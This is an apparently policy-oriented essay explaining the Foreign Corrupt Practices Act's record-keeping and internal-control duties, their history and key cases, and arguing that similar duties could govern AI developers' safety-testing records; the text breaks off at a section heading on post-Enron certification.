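# The record-keeping and internal-control duties of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act as a model for AI safety testing records

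## The 1977 law, and the AI developers it now covers

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 (FCPA) is a United States law best known for banning bribes to foreign officials. It also amended the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 to give companies with publicly traded securities two duties, which lawyers call the accounting provisions. These companies must keep books and records that accurately reflect their transactions and what they do with their assets. They must also maintain internal accounting controls, which are procedures for making sure that transactions have management's approval and are recorded in the books.

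Under the Act's record-keeping and internal-control duties, the management of a listed company is legally responsible for the accuracy of its financial records. Could the law make management responsible for safety testing records in the same way? Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models are now listed on US exchanges. They test those models for dangerous abilities before release and keep the results themselves, and the public mostly sees what they choose to publish. Investors in the early 1970s had more protection because outside auditors checked company accounts, yet executives still hid bribes from the auditors.

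### Hidden funds and false entries

The accounting provisions grew out of the Watergate scandal. In 1973 the special prosecutor's investigation led to charges that several corporations and their executives had used company money for illegal campaign contributions. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that enforces the securities laws, wanted to know how the companies had accounted for the money. It reported its findings to the Senate in *Questionable and Illegal Corporate Payments and Practices* (1976). Its staff had found falsified financial records and "slush funds", money kept outside the normal accounts that one or a few executives could spend without explanation. Some of this money had gone to domestic politicians and some to foreign officials.

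The SEC alleged that the General Tire and Rubber Company, under its president's direction, had moved money into politics through purported bonuses and salary increases. It also alleged that a separate fund of as much as $3.9 million had paid foreign officials, among others. General Tire settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Other companies had paid suspicious commissions to sales agents abroad, and the SEC thought it reasonable to assume that agents had often passed part of the money on to officials. Such entries are hard to catch because the company did pay the agent the recorded sum, and only the stated purpose is false. Lockheed, the aircraft maker, kept payments out of its books altogether. The SEC charged that these came to at least $25 million from 1970 on, as Representative John Murphy recalled when he opened the hearings in the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign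 Commerce's *Foreign Payments Disclosure* (1977).

Much of the evidence came from the companies themselves. The SEC invited them to investigate their own conduct, using people who had taken no part in it, and to give its enforcement staff access to the results. A company that did so improved its chances of avoiding a lawsuit. By the spring of 1976, the SEC had disclosures from 95 of the more than 9,000 companies that filed reports with it. Some of the 95 had only restated a policy against bribery or announced an inquiry, and the SEC suspected that other companies were keeping quiet. In 46 cases, the company conceded that at least one member of its management had known of the conduct, approved it or taken part. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later reported in *Impact of Foreign Corrupt Practices Act on U.S. Business* (1981) that more than 450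 companies had admitted to questionable or illegal payments totaling over $300 million.

Executives who pay bribes are unlikely to record them as bribes, a point the SEC called central to the legislation it proposed. Nearly every case it had seen involved false or inadequate records, which had kept auditors, shareholders and outside directors (board members who do not work for the company) from learning of the payments. So the SEC often treated a falsified record as a reason for disclosure or enforcement even when the payment was small. It also held that the existing duty to file accurate financial statements implied a duty to base them on truthful books, and it wanted Congress to make that implied duty explicit.

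### Disclosure, a ban, or better books

Bribing a foreign official was not yet a crime under US law. According to a July 1975 survey that the SEC cited, nearly half of American business executives saw nothing wrong with paying foreign officials to win or keep contracts. Four companies told the SEC that they intended to keep making certain questionable payments.

Congress could outlaw foreign bribery or force companies to disclose it, and the SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform* traces the debate between these two approaches. In March 1976 Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin introduced a bill that made foreign bribery illegal and required companies to disclose their foreign sales agents and keep strict records. Senator Frank Church of Idaho spoke for those who thought a ban was unenforceable and expected publicity to deter bribery. President Ford's task force, led by Commerce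 Secretary Elliot Richardson, also favored disclosure. Richardson thought a criminal ban would be "very difficult if not impossible" to enforce and would conflict with disclosure, presumably because few companies would report their own crimes. Jimmy Carter, then running against Ford, objected that the administration's plan would let corporations bribe as long as they told the Department of Commerce.

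The SEC took no side in this dispute. Its chairman, Roderick Hills, thought existing tools were mostly sufficient, and the SEC considered a ban to be a question of national policy, with effects on trade and foreign relations that were outside the purposes of securities law. Its narrower draft bill required companies to keep accurate books and maintain internal accounting controls, and made it unlawful for anyone to falsify accounting records or mislead an auditor. The SEC copied the objectives of the controls from the accounting profession's auditing standards, expecting companies and accountants to understand them easily.

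Proxmire added the SEC's text to his ban, and the Senate passed the combined bill in September 1976. The bill died in a House committee because time ran short and the accounting industry opposed it. *An Examination of the Accounting Provisions of the FCPA* (Feller, 1982), by a securities lawyer who co-chaired an American Bar Association committee on revising the law, reports that accountants had warned that the borrowed wording served special accounting purposes and that other people would not understand it. Meanwhile, the SEC acted without Congress. At its request, the New York Stock Exchange began to require listed companies to have independent audit committees, and in January 1977 the SEC proposed its own record-keeping rules.

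Proxmire reintroduced his bill that same month. Carter was now president, and the SEC Historical Society recounts that his administration fully supported the bill by July. The Senate Banking Committee set out its case in Senate Report 95-114. GAO found that the Senate and House reports both showed Congress regarded bribery as unethical, unnecessary for success in business and harmful to relations with foreign governments. The negotiators who reconciled the two chambers' versions removed the ban on false statements to accountants and added a national security exception to the books-and-records duty, according to a chronology by Corporate Compliance Insights. Congress passed the final bill unanimously in December 1977, and Carter signed it.

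Congress therefore regulated both bribes and company records, and it meant the two parts of the law to work together. Richardson's objection helps to explain why. To prove a bribe, prosecutors need evidence of a secret payment, often from witnesses in a country whose government would rather not help. A false entry is in the company's own files, where an auditor may find it and the SEC can demand to see it. An executive who plans a bribe must now either record it honestly or commit a second violation to hide it. This does not stop someone who is confident of escaping notice. But the SEC had seen very few cases in which a company paid bribes, kept proper records and told both its auditors and its directors, which suggests that the payments depended heavily on concealment.

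### Why the duties reach companies that never trade abroad

The accounting provisions apply to "issuers", and a company can become one in three ways. It can list securities on a US exchange, which requires it to register them under Section 12(b) of the Exchange Act. It can grow past the thresholds in Section 12(g), which cover some companies whose shares don't trade on an exchange. Or it can sell securities to the public under a registration statement, after which Section 15(d) requires it to file regular reports. The SEC named all three classes in its 1976 draft, and the bill the Senate passed that September used the same wording.

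The definition covers companies whether or not they do business abroad. The SEC was concerned about investors, who could not judge how managers had used their money if the books were false. A false entry about a campaign contribution in Ohio misleads them as much as one about a payment in Tokyo. The scandal had started with domestic politics, and 26 of the 95 companies had reported political contributions inside the United States.

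The law surprised many companies. Feller describes people who had never heard of foreign bribery and "woke up one day" to a law that applied to them in significant ways. A former SEC official whom he cites called it the most extensive application of federal securities law to companies' internal affairs since the original statutes of 1933 and 1934. Until then, those laws had mainly required disclosure. The accounting provisions gave the SEC some authority over how a company kept its records and ran its controls, whether or not it published anything false. Supporters of a similar duty for AI safety records can cite this as a precedent for Congress regulating the records behind a company's published reports as well as the reports themselves.

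The FCPA's ban on bribery covers more companies than its record-keeping duties do. *Senate Report 105-277* explained in 1998 that the ban binds both issuers and "domestic concerns", meaning all other US nationals and companies. The duty to keep accurate books applies only to issuers, so the FCPA does not impose it on private American companies.

### Which AI developers are issuers

Most of the large American developers are issuers as of December 2026. Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia have had listed shares for years. SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026. Whether a listed parent's duties extend to its subsidiaries was debated in the law's first years. The statute mentions only issuers, but Feller thought it fairly clear that leaving subsidiaries out would defeat the law's purpose. On that reading, SpaceX cannot exempt xAI's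 books from the law by keeping them in a separate company.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the newest of the group. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after an offering and private placement that raised $107.3 billion, the largest listing on record (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). After a close reading of the company's registration statement, Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) concluded that a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely. The SEC's case in 1976 rested on shareholders' need to assess management. Anthropic's shareholders may use its accounts to do that, but they will have little power to replace management, so a legal duty that the SEC can enforce without their votes is more important.

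OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a notable exception. It had no publicly traded shares when Anthropic listed, so Constantin could describe Anthropic as the first big "pure-play" AI stock, meaning stock in a company that does little besides AI. An unlisted developer can still become an issuer by registering a public offering or by passing the Section 12(g) thresholds. Until then, it must obey the ban on bribery but not the accounting provisions. A record-keeping duty modelled on the FCPA and confined to issuers would have the same gap, and a developer could avoid the duty by remaining private.

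Whether the law's record-keeping and internal-control duties apply to a Chinese developer depends on where it lists its shares. A foreign company that lists on a US exchange has to register its securities there and becomes an issuer, as Alibaba did when it listed in New York in 2014. Listing only in Hong Kong does not make a company an issuer.

All these companies must keep accurate records of their transactions and assets. It is harder to say whether any part of that duty applies to the records they make when they test a model.

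### From a test to a release

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and wants to know whether it could help someone make a nerve agent. Its staff put several hundred questions to the model and score the answers. This is a safety evaluation, a test of what dangerous things a model can do or tends to do. The testing software saves an evaluation log, which ought to contain the version of the model, the settings, the full transcripts, the scores and any runs that staff excluded, perhaps because a server crashed. Staff then compare the scores with the company's safety framework, its published policy on which test results require which safeguards or stop a release. Managers make a release decision, which may be to offer the model to the public, to selected customers or only to the company's own employees. If the model goes on sale, the company usually publishes a system card, a document that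 reports the safety evaluations.

Outsiders read the system card but seldom see the log, much as shareholders read the annual report but never see the ledger. Suppose the model gave dangerous answers in twenty of the runs, and an employee marked those twenty as server crashes. The danger score in the system card would be lower. Its arithmetic would be correct, and a reader outside the company could no more spot the problem than a General Tire shareholder could tell a bonus from a campaign contribution.

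## What accurate books and records means

The books-and-records duty, a single clause of the Securities Exchange Act (Section 13(b)(2)(A)), now covers entries like the purported bonuses at General Tire. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act 15 USC 78m* (2020) requires an issuer to make and keep "books, records, and accounts" that reflect its transactions and the dispositions of its assets "accurately and fairly", but only "in reasonable detail". The clause is 25 words long, and judges have rarely had to interpret it because companies tend to settle. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) said the agency's staff knew of only one court decision that discussed the accounting provisions in any detail.

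That decision was about World-Wide Coin Investments, an Atlanta rare coin dealer whose shares traded on the Boston Stock Exchange. When Joseph Hale bought control in July 1979, the company had over 40 employees and more than $2 million in assets. Two years later it had three employees and less than $500,000 in assets. In *SEC v. World-Wide Coin Investments, Ltd*, Judge Vining (1983) ruled that the company, with Hale's help, had violated both accounting provisions. This was the first such case to go through a full trial.

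### The clause, phrase by phrase

Because a company must "make and keep" records, it can break the law by having none. World-Wide's employees bought and sold coins without writing any source documents, so it was virtually impossible to tell whether an item had sold at a profit or a loss. The company also wrote checks worth more than $1.7 million to Hale, his other companies or "cash" without adequate paperwork. The clause does not list the documents a company must create, and Vining thought Congress had left that choice to management.

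The Act's requirement to keep records "accurately" can be met in more than one way. Critics of the bill had pointed out that accounting often allows more than one right answer. Suppose a dealer buys a coin for $100, buys an identical one for $150 and then sells one of them. The dealer records the remaining coin at $150 if the older coin is treated as sold first, or at $100 if the newer one is. Both methods are acceptable, and either figure is accurate if the dealer applies the method honestly. Vining quoted Congress's explanation that records should follow "accepted methods of recording economic events". The duty therefore relies on accountants having agreed on such methods.

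Hale traded commemorative medallions to the company for new shares. He valued the bronze ones at $195,000, and the company entered his inflated values in its books. The auditors cut the figure for the bronze medallions to $60,000, and the best offer anyone made for them was about $19,500.

A record can also mislead even if every statement in it is true. Feller describes a seller who sends a customer an invoice for $100 but has separately agreed to a 10% discount if the customer buys $50 million in six months. Lawyers disagreed over whether the invoice was inaccurate because it left out the discount. Feller thought the answer might depend partly on whether the auditors could see both documents.

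Congress added "in reasonable detail" at the last moment in 1977, out of concern that an unqualified duty would demand unrealistic precision. It did not define the phrase until 1988, when it chose the level of detail that would satisfy "prudent officials in the conduct of their ...". An earlier bill, which passed only the Senate, had referred to prudent "individuals" and included a comparison of costs and benefits in the definition. Feller objected that the test should be how a prudent businessman would run a similar business. Congress changed "individuals" to "officials", kept "their own affairs" and moved the discussion of costs to the committee report, which says that reasonableness involves weighing several factors, including the cost of compliance. A prudent finance director would want to know what $50,000 of her own money had bought, but might not care which department used a box of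 pens.

### What the SEC does not have to prove

Much of securities law ignores errors too small to matter to investors. A fact is "material" if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Several groups asked Congress to limit the books-and-records duty to material errors, but the clause contains no such limit. The SEC staff's bulletin concludes that managers who deliberately misstate a series of items may be breaking the law even if the misstatements are immaterial both individually and together. A materiality limit would make the duty of little use against bribery at a large company, where few bribes are big enough to affect the accounts noticeably.

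In a civil case against the company, the SEC also does not have to prove scienter, the intent or knowledge that fraud requires. Criminal charges do require knowledge. World-Wide's defendants argued that the SEC had to prove scienter in their civil case too. Vining answered that the clause does not mention intent and that an innocent error can lead to the misuse of assets just as a deliberate one can. He added that requiring intent would make enforcement extremely difficult because it is hard to prove. In practice the SEC has been more lenient. In January 1981, hoping to head off amendments in Congress, it announced that it would sue only over knowing or reckless conduct. Feller called this "in a sense, a scienter standard", though the policy did not change the statute.

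The SEC also does not need to prove a bribe. A bribery charge requires prosecutors to show corrupt intent, the involvement of a foreign official and an aim of winning or keeping business. In *FCPA Prosecutions*, Deming considers a records case simpler because the main question is whether a document is false. The Department of Justice and SEC's joint *Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* gives the example of an improper payment made without any use of interstate commerce. The bribery charge fails, but the company may still be liable for recording the payment inaccurately.

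The duty applies even to payments that the FCPA allows. A company may make "expediting payments", small sums that get an official to do a routine job faster, but it must not disguise them in its books. Deming points out that such payments are illegal in the official's own country, so recording them accurately may expose the company to an investigation there.

Securities fraud is a separate offense and is harder to prove. Under Section 10(b) of the Exchange Act and the SEC's Rule 10b-5, the SEC must show a material false statement or misleading omission made in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. It must also show scienter, which courts take to mean knowing misconduct or severe recklessness. World-Wide committed fraud as well as keeping bad books. When Hale offered to buy out the other shareholders, his offer document left out the board's demand for an independent appraisal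 of the medallions. But a company can keep false records without defrauding investors. Bribes and consulting fees are both expenses, so recording a bribe as a consulting fee leaves pre-tax profit unchanged, and the totals in the annual report may still be correct.

### Rules for individuals

The books-and-records duty falls on the company, but individuals make the false entries. Before Congress acted, the SEC proposed rules that included bans on falsifying a company's records and misleading its accountants, as the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire later recounted. Congress dropped the protection for auditors from its bill, but the SEC restored it in *Regulation 13b-2* (1979), which contains versions of both bans.

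Rule 13b2-1 forbids anyone to falsify a record covered by the books-and-records duty, or to cause someone else to falsify it. It applies to a junior bookkeeper as much as to a chief executive. Deming thinks prosecutors could even charge an outside supplier who knowingly helps create a false invoice.

Rule 13b2-2 protects the audit by barring directors and officers from making materially false or misleading statements to an accountant in connection with an audit or an SEC filing, or misleading the accountant by leaving out a material fact. Materiality therefore matters in what an executive tells the auditor about a record, though it is irrelevant to the record itself. Congress ordered tougher rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after a series of accounting scandals. The SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* then banned officers, directors and people acting under their direction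 from trying to coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence an auditor. A person can violate this ban through carelessness, because it applies if they "knew or should have known" that the attempt, if successful, could make the financial statements materially misleading.

### A $50,000 consulting fee

Suppose a listed manufacturer pays a foreign customs official $50,000 through a sales agent and records the payment in its ledger as "consulting fee, market study". The manufacturer is an issuer, the ledger is one of its books and the payment is a transaction. The description is false even if the date, amount and payee are right, and the Department of Justice and the SEC hold that the latitude in "reasonable detail" never makes it appropriate to mischaracterize a transaction. The SEC can win a civil case against the company by showing that there was no market study, without tracing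 the money to the official or proving that senior managers knew. The salesperson who arranged the invoice has violated Rule 13b2-1, and a finance chief who knowingly gives the auditors false assurances about the study may have violated Rule 13b2-2.

Whether this was fraud would be less clear. The sum is tiny compared with a large manufacturer's profits, so it might not be material, although the SEC's staff say that concealing an unlawful transaction can make a small misstatement material. The SEC would also have to prove scienter.

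The law has no minimum amount, so a false entry for a $500 bribe violates it just as one for a larger bribe does. In the Act's early years, some SEC staff members suggested that an employee had violated it by claiming $20 for a taxi to the airport after driving there instead. But the Department of Justice and the SEC say their cases have typically involved either large bribes or systematic, widespread misreporting of smaller ones. A company would probably not face a case over one misreported $500 bribe, but it might over a hundred.

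Now suppose there was no bribe, and the manufacturer paid a law firm $50,000 that a clerk mistakenly recorded as consulting. On Vining's reading, the clerk's innocence does not protect the company. The phrase "in reasonable detail" probably does, because the SEC staff consider that insignificant errors from routine processing generally do not make books inaccurate in that sense. The company's position is weaker if managers notice the error and leave it, because the staff think leaving an error is unlikely to be reasonable when correcting it costs little. It is weaker still if the payment was a bribe and the clerk honestly copied a false invoice from the salesperson. The company's record is then false, and the salesperson caused the falsification.

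### Which records count

Lawyers agree that the duty covers ledgers and invoices, but they have argued since the 1970s about whether it also covers a company's other files. The answer matters to any business that keeps its most important records outside the finance department, including AI developers.

The broad reading starts from the definition of "records" in Section 3(a)(37) of the Exchange Act. As Feller quotes it, the definition includes correspondence, memoranda, tapes and "transcribed information of any type", in ordinary or machine language. Daniel Goelzer, who later became the SEC's general counsel, argued in 1979 that, under this definition, the duty covered "virtually any tangible embodiment of information" that a company makes or keeps. The clause's wording gives this reading some support, because Congress wrote "books, records, and accounts", and "records" would add little if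 it meant only accounting records. Feller thought Congress had intended a narrower duty, and complained that someone might be in trouble if his private notes failed to say what he meant.

Vining adopted Goelzer's sentence almost word for word in 1983 and gave tape recordings and computer printouts as examples. But he left out Goelzer's qualification, "at least if it pertains to the recording of 'economic events'". The case did not require so wide a definition, because World-Wide's failures involved checks, inventory and loans, which count as transactions or assets on any reading.

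Levy and Fretto (2017), two lawyers then at Paul Hastings, make the best-developed case for a narrow reading in *The SEC's Unlawful and Dangerous Expansion of the Exchange Act*. They argue that the clause covers only records that reflect transactions and dispositions of assets, which are accounting terms. A "disposition" means giving an asset up, for instance by selling it, rather than merely using it. They also cite Congress's title for this part of the FCPA, "Accounting Standards", and a remark by Senator John Tower that the purpose was to let companies derive proper financial statements from their books.

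Levy and Fretto objected to two settlements from late 2016. JPMorgan had given jobs and internships to people connected with foreign officials, and the SEC treated the bank's internal hiring questionnaires as books and records. United Airlines had revived an unprofitable route from Newark to South Carolina at the request of the chairman of the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which had United business pending. The SEC defined the decision to fly the route as "the Transaction" and charged that United's records did not fairly reflect the "use of assets", partly because nobody had obtained the written approvals that company policy required. Because both cases settled, no court ruled on either theory.

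The two readings conflict less than they seem to. The definition of "records" determines what form a record can take, and a tape or a computer file plainly qualifies. The rest of the clause limits what the record must be about. Levy and Fretto have the stronger argument on that point, because the duty is to reflect transactions and dispositions of assets, and even Goelzer limited his claim to economic events. But Levy and Fretto go too far in claiming that the clause requires only the records needed to keep published financial statements free of material error. That would add a materiality test that the clause lacks, and at a large enough company it could excuse the $50,000 consulting fee.

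JPMorgan's questionnaires are a borderline case. The SEC could argue that wages are transactions and that a questionnaire records why the bank agreed to pay them, much as an invoice records the reason for a payment. Deming expects courts to consider how closely a record is connected to financial statements, internal controls or audits, and would include board minutes, spending authorizations and even records of compliance programs. The United settlement is harder to defend, because the SEC had to call a management decision a transaction in order to say that the company had failed to record a transaction.

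## What internal accounting controls are

If any clerk can send $50,000 to a stranger without approval, accurate books will only record the loss. The FCPA therefore also regulates the procedures around the books. Section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Exchange Act requires an issuer to "devise and maintain" a system of internal accounting controls that gives "reasonable assurances" of meeting four objectives.

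### The four objectives

The provision is only about a hundred words long in the Department of Justice's copy of the statute, *Anti-Bribery and Books & Records Provisions of The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2004). Its objectives are easiest to understand in the context of an ordinary business, such as a wholesaler of power tools.

Transactions need management's authorization, which can be general or specific. The wholesaler's directors might give buyers general authorization to order up to $5,000 of stock, but vote on a specific authorization to buy a new warehouse. A common control requires two signatures on payments above a set limit, so an employee who wants to pay a false invoice above that limit must deceive or recruit a colleague.

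The company must also record transactions well enough to prepare its financial statements and keep track of its assets. The wholesaler could number its delivery notes in sequence and have someone look for missing numbers each week, because a gap may mean that goods left without an invoice.

Only people with management's authorization may have access to assets. For the drills, a locked storeroom may be enough if the company keeps track of who has the keys.

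Finally, the company must compare its records with its actual assets "at reasonable intervals" and act on any differences. If the books show 400 drills and a stock count finds 388, somebody has to find out what happened to the other 12. The count can reveal errors in the books because the drills exist independently of what anyone records.

The SEC had copied these objectives from section 320.28 of Statement on Auditing Standards No. 1, which dates from 1972. Auditors already used them to judge their clients' controls, so Congress did not have to invent a test or ask the SEC to write one. In *The Accounting Provisions of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (1981), Harold Williams, then chairman of the SEC, explained that Congress had not authorized the agency to prescribe companies' records, although it could prescribe stockbrokers' records. He said the Act's main aim was to make companies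 with poor controls meet "the standards of their better managed peers". That approach requires well-managed companies whose practice is worth copying. In a field without them, Congress or a regulator would have to supply much more of the detail.

Williams's speech, the SEC's policy statement of January 1981, also used the four objectives to limit the books-and-records duty. Williams said that records unrelated to those objectives or to audits fell outside the accounting provisions. Two years later, in the World-Wide Coin case, Judge Vining read the duty much more broadly. A policy statement does not bind a court, but an AI developer could quote this one to argue that the law does not cover its evaluation logs.

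The objectives all concern transactions and assets. In 2024 a federal judge limited the SEC's attempt to use the provision against the software company SolarWinds over a cybersecurity breach (Downes, Friedlander and colleagues, 2024, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*).

### How much assurance is reasonable

No system can guarantee all this, and the law requires only "reasonable assurances". Feller points out that the auditing literature had already defined that phrase as basically a matter of cost and benefit. Suppose a coin dealer has a 10% chance each year of losing $1 million of stock to thieves, and an alarm costing $20,000 a year would halve that chance. The alarm would save $50,000 a year on average, so it is worth buying. For a cement dealer with the same chance of losing $100,000 of stock, it would save only $5,000 a year, less than it costs. Harold Williams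 also contrasted dealers in precious metals with dealers in cement, and said that companies should not ordinarily spend thousands of dollars "conserving hundreds".

Williams also assured companies that they need not choose the most effective control available, or adopt every control that would pay for itself, as long as their choices are reasonable. But he rejected a materiality test for controls, reasoning that no competent manager would run a system that ignored every error too small to matter to investors.

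In 1988 Congress defined "reasonable assurances" by the same "prudent officials" test as "reasonable detail." *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Amendments of 1988* (Brennan, 1990) reports that the negotiators worried a pure cost-benefit standard would weaken companies' existing controls. Brennan, a professor of legal studies, thought the new wording raised more questions than it answered, including how prudent an official has to be.

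It is also unclear whose costs and benefits the official should count. A bribe that wins a contract is profitable unless someone discovers it, so a company that considered only its own profits might see little benefit in a control that prevents bribes. This problem would be greater for AI safety testing, because if a developer released a dangerous model by mistake, much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. A duty copied from the FCPA would need to require managers to count that harm.

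The standard is reasonable assurance, so a control can fail without putting the company in breach. Suppose an employee of the wholesaler copies the storeroom key and steals a dozen drills. The next stock count reveals the shortage, and managers change the lock and report the theft. In Harold Williams's view, this would show that the system was effective, provided no senior official took part. He expected a good system to have only isolated failures and to give the company a reasonable chance of finding them promptly.

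A company can also be in breach without having lost anything. If the wholesaler lets one man hold the key, keep the stock records and do the count, it has only his word that no drills are missing, even if he is honest. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis warns clients that they may feel "at the SEC's mercy" during an investigation even if nobody ever finds an improper payment. This risk was small in the early years, because every case the SEC had brought under the accounting provisions by January 1981 also involved other violations.

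### A coin dealer without controls

World-Wide Coin Investments needed better controls than most companies because its inventory was valuable and easy to carry away. Joseph Hale was well qualified to provide them. He had been a national bank examiner and had worked as an accountant and auditor for General Motors and the Glidden Company, where, Vining noted, he learned the importance of internal controls.

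In November 1979, about three months after Hale took over, the company's auditors wrote to him with "grave concern". Vining recounted that one employee kept the cash journals and the general ledger, filed the sales invoices, made the bank deposits, reconciled the bank statements and issued the checks. That employee could have written himself a check, entered it as a purchase of coins and then confirmed that the bank statement agreed with the books. According to Vining, an audit also found that any employee could get at the precious metals and that nobody had to record taking stock out of the vault.

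Hale did nothing about the letter. The company dismissed the auditors who had written it, and their replacements declined to give an opinion on the 1980 accounts. When the SEC sued in August 1981, its complaint chiefly concerned the collapse of the company's controls and accounting. The coin historian Pete Smith (2026), in *World-Wide Coin Investments*, quotes Vining's summary of the case, which includes the company's failures to keep general ledgers and to reconcile five checking accounts.

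The company also failed to control its own shares. The bank that handled its share transfers issued Hale 300,000 new shares in exchange for his overpriced medallions, after receiving minutes in which the board approved the deal. But the other people at the meeting remembered no such vote, according to the United States' *Brief of Appellee* (1985) in Hale's criminal case. The bank had received evidence of authorization, as a good control requires, but the evidence was false. The person inside the company best placed to object was Floyd Seibert, the audit committee's only member, who also sat on the board of another company that Hale controlled.

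Vining ruled for the SEC on every count. He ordered Hale and Seibert to hire an independent auditor to trace all money and stock that had come in or gone out since July 1979, and to return any World-Wide shares they held. The company had to tell its shareholders everything material that had happened in that period.

Vining's opinion defines internal accounting controls as the part of a company's wider control system that gives cost-effective protection against unauthorized use of assets and reasonable assurance that the financial records are reliable enough for outside reporting. Vining distinguished these controls from the accounting system, which processes transactions. Controls are meant to prevent or catch errors and irregularities in that system, so under this definition World-Wide would have needed them even if its bookkeeper had never made a mistake.

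Vining admitted that the law contained "no specific standards" for judging whether controls are sufficient, and that knowledgeable people could reach "totally different conclusions" about the same system. The lack of standards matters more when a company has hundreds of procedures and the SEC objects to one than it did at World-Wide, which had hardly any controls to evaluate. According to the legal publisher PubK, Mike Koehler, who writes the website FCPA Professor, argues that the SEC treats a departure from "best practices" as a violation.

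Koehler's complaint is fair, but a detailed list of required controls would make the cement dealer pay for protection it did not need, and a company could follow the list while ignoring an obvious danger specific to its business. Under the present law, a company chooses its own controls but cannot be certain they will satisfy the SEC.

### Who is liable for a knowing violation

The issuer must maintain the controls, but Section 13(b)(5), which Congress added in 1988, applies to any person. It forbids knowingly circumventing a system of internal accounting controls, knowingly failing to implement one, and knowingly falsifying the company's books.

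A manager at the wholesaler would circumvent the controls by splitting a $12,000 payment into three of $4,000 to stay under the limit above which a second person must sign. A finance chief would fail to implement them by announcing the two-signature rule and then knowingly letting the payments office ignore it.

Congress added this section partly to calm fears of prosecution. Under the 1977 law, a willful violation of the accounting provisions could bring a fine of up to $10,000 and five years in prison. Feller recalls that, on a literal reading of the law, a company that discovered a faulty control had already violated it and could face criminal penalties. More than half the companies that answered GAO's survey thought complying with the FCPA cost more than it was worth. But according to Brennan's figures, about 77% of the answers on how much compliance had raised accounting costs were "some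 extent" or less.

Since 1988, failing to meet the accounting provisions has been a crime only if the conduct is of the kind that Section 13(b)(5) forbids, such as deliberate falsification. Companies that are merely careless are not prosecuted, but the SEC can still bring a civil case against them over weak controls or inaccurate books. Brennan considers this limit on prosecution a codification of existing policy, because the SEC had already said that it would recommend prosecution only in the most serious cases. Senator Proxmire, who had introduced the original bill, accused the drafters of the 1988 amendments of killing the law, but he was speaking mainly of its ban on bribery.

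The new limit would not have helped Hale. A jury had already convicted him of perjury and six securities offenses, including record-keeping violations. The perjury charge concerned his testimony at the SEC's civil trial that the board had approved the exchange of medallions for shares. Smith reports that in February 1985 a court sentenced him to five years in prison, fined him $60,000 and ordered him to pay $175,000 in restitution.

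The SEC also uses Section 13(b)(5) in civil cases against executives who neglect controls. Rita McConville was the chief financial officer of Akorn, a drug manufacturer, until March 2001. Judge Ann Williams's opinion in *Rita J. McConville v. United States Securities and Exchange Commission* (2006) describes how Akorn's billing had once been split among three offices with different software. Akorn then adopted one program, found it inadequate and bought another, but never moved the old accounts over. In February 2000 its auditors, Deloitte, warned the board that management was not reviewing unpaid bills in detail. Management promised a complete cleanup by the end of August but did not deliver it.

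The consequences appeared in a dispute with Akorn's largest customer, Cardinal Health. Akorn's records showed that Cardinal owed it about $4 million, while Cardinal's showed that Akorn owed Cardinal about $800,000. McConville nevertheless told Deloitte that staff were successfully reconciling the accounts. On April 17, 2001, after the board had demoted her, she signed a letter telling the auditors that nothing had happened since February that they needed to know about. The annual report Akorn filed that day showed a profit of about $2.2 million for 2000. Eighteen months later, Akorn published a corrected figure, a loss of $2.4 million.

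Judge Williams gave three examples of internal controls, and all are routine:

- a review of records, by people or software, to check that they are complete, accurate and authentic
- a method for recording transactions completely and accurately
- a reconciliation of accounting entries to detect errors

Akorn had never reconciled the accounts of its five main wholesalers, which made up about 60% of what customers owed it. The court upheld the SEC's finding that McConville had violated Section 13(b)(5) by failing to implement and maintain controls.

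The section requires knowledge, but the opinion does not discuss that requirement separately. It relies on the same evidence as the records charge, and in its discussion of fraud it finds that McConville was "well aware" of the disorder in her department. She could hardly deny this, since she had helped write management's reply to Deloitte's warning. Hale had received a similar letter from his auditors. Outside auditors cannot force a company to repair its controls, but once they have described a fault in writing, an executive who does not fix it can no longer claim not to have known about it.

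An administrative judge had ordered McConville to give up nine months of her salary, but the SEC dropped that part of the penalty and only ordered her not to violate the securities laws again. She had given her assurances privately, in letters to the auditors, because Congress did not require senior officers to certify their companies' controls publicly until 2002.

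## How managers came to certify their controls, and whether it worked

Akorn's shareholders never saw the letter that Rita McConville signed for the auditors in April 2001. Under the 1977 law, investors generally didn't find out that a company's controls had failed until it corrected its accounts or the SEC sued it.

The SEC had tried to change this soon after the Act passed by proposing that management report publicly on the company's accounting controls. GAO described the reaction in its 1981 report. Accounting firms objected that the costs could be limitless without a materiality threshold, and that auditors would end up inventing criteria the SEC had declined to set. Some people regarded the proposed report as a statement of compliance with the Act, so a company that admitted to a weak control might be admitting a violation. The SEC did not adopt the rule.

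### What companies did under the 1977 law alone

Companies changed a good deal even without a public report. GAO sent questionnaires to 250 of them, picked at random in equal numbers from the 500 largest US industrial firms and the next 500. Almost all that replied said the Act had made them review their audit and control procedures, and more than three quarters of those that did had made changes. Many documented and tested their controls more thoroughly. Over a fifth had given their internal auditors, the employees who check a company's own procedures, noticeably more staff, training or independence.

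Of the 55% of companies that thought compliance had cost more than it was worth, half said it had raised their accounting and auditing costs by 11% to 35%, and another 22% reported a larger increase.

GAO chose its sample at random, so these answers are fairly representative of large industrial firms. But the companies were describing themselves to an arm of Congress, about a law that then carried criminal penalties for faulty controls. GAO also had no comparison group, and more than half the companies had already revised their codes of conduct in the four years before the Act, while the scandals were in the news. Some of the later changes might have happened anyway. The survey shows a lot of new work on controls, but not that the books became more accurate. A separate study of internal control, which GAO cites, found that some corporate officials considered the extra documentation "a paper-gathering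 exercise" to protect them if the SEC questioned them.

### Signatures after Enron

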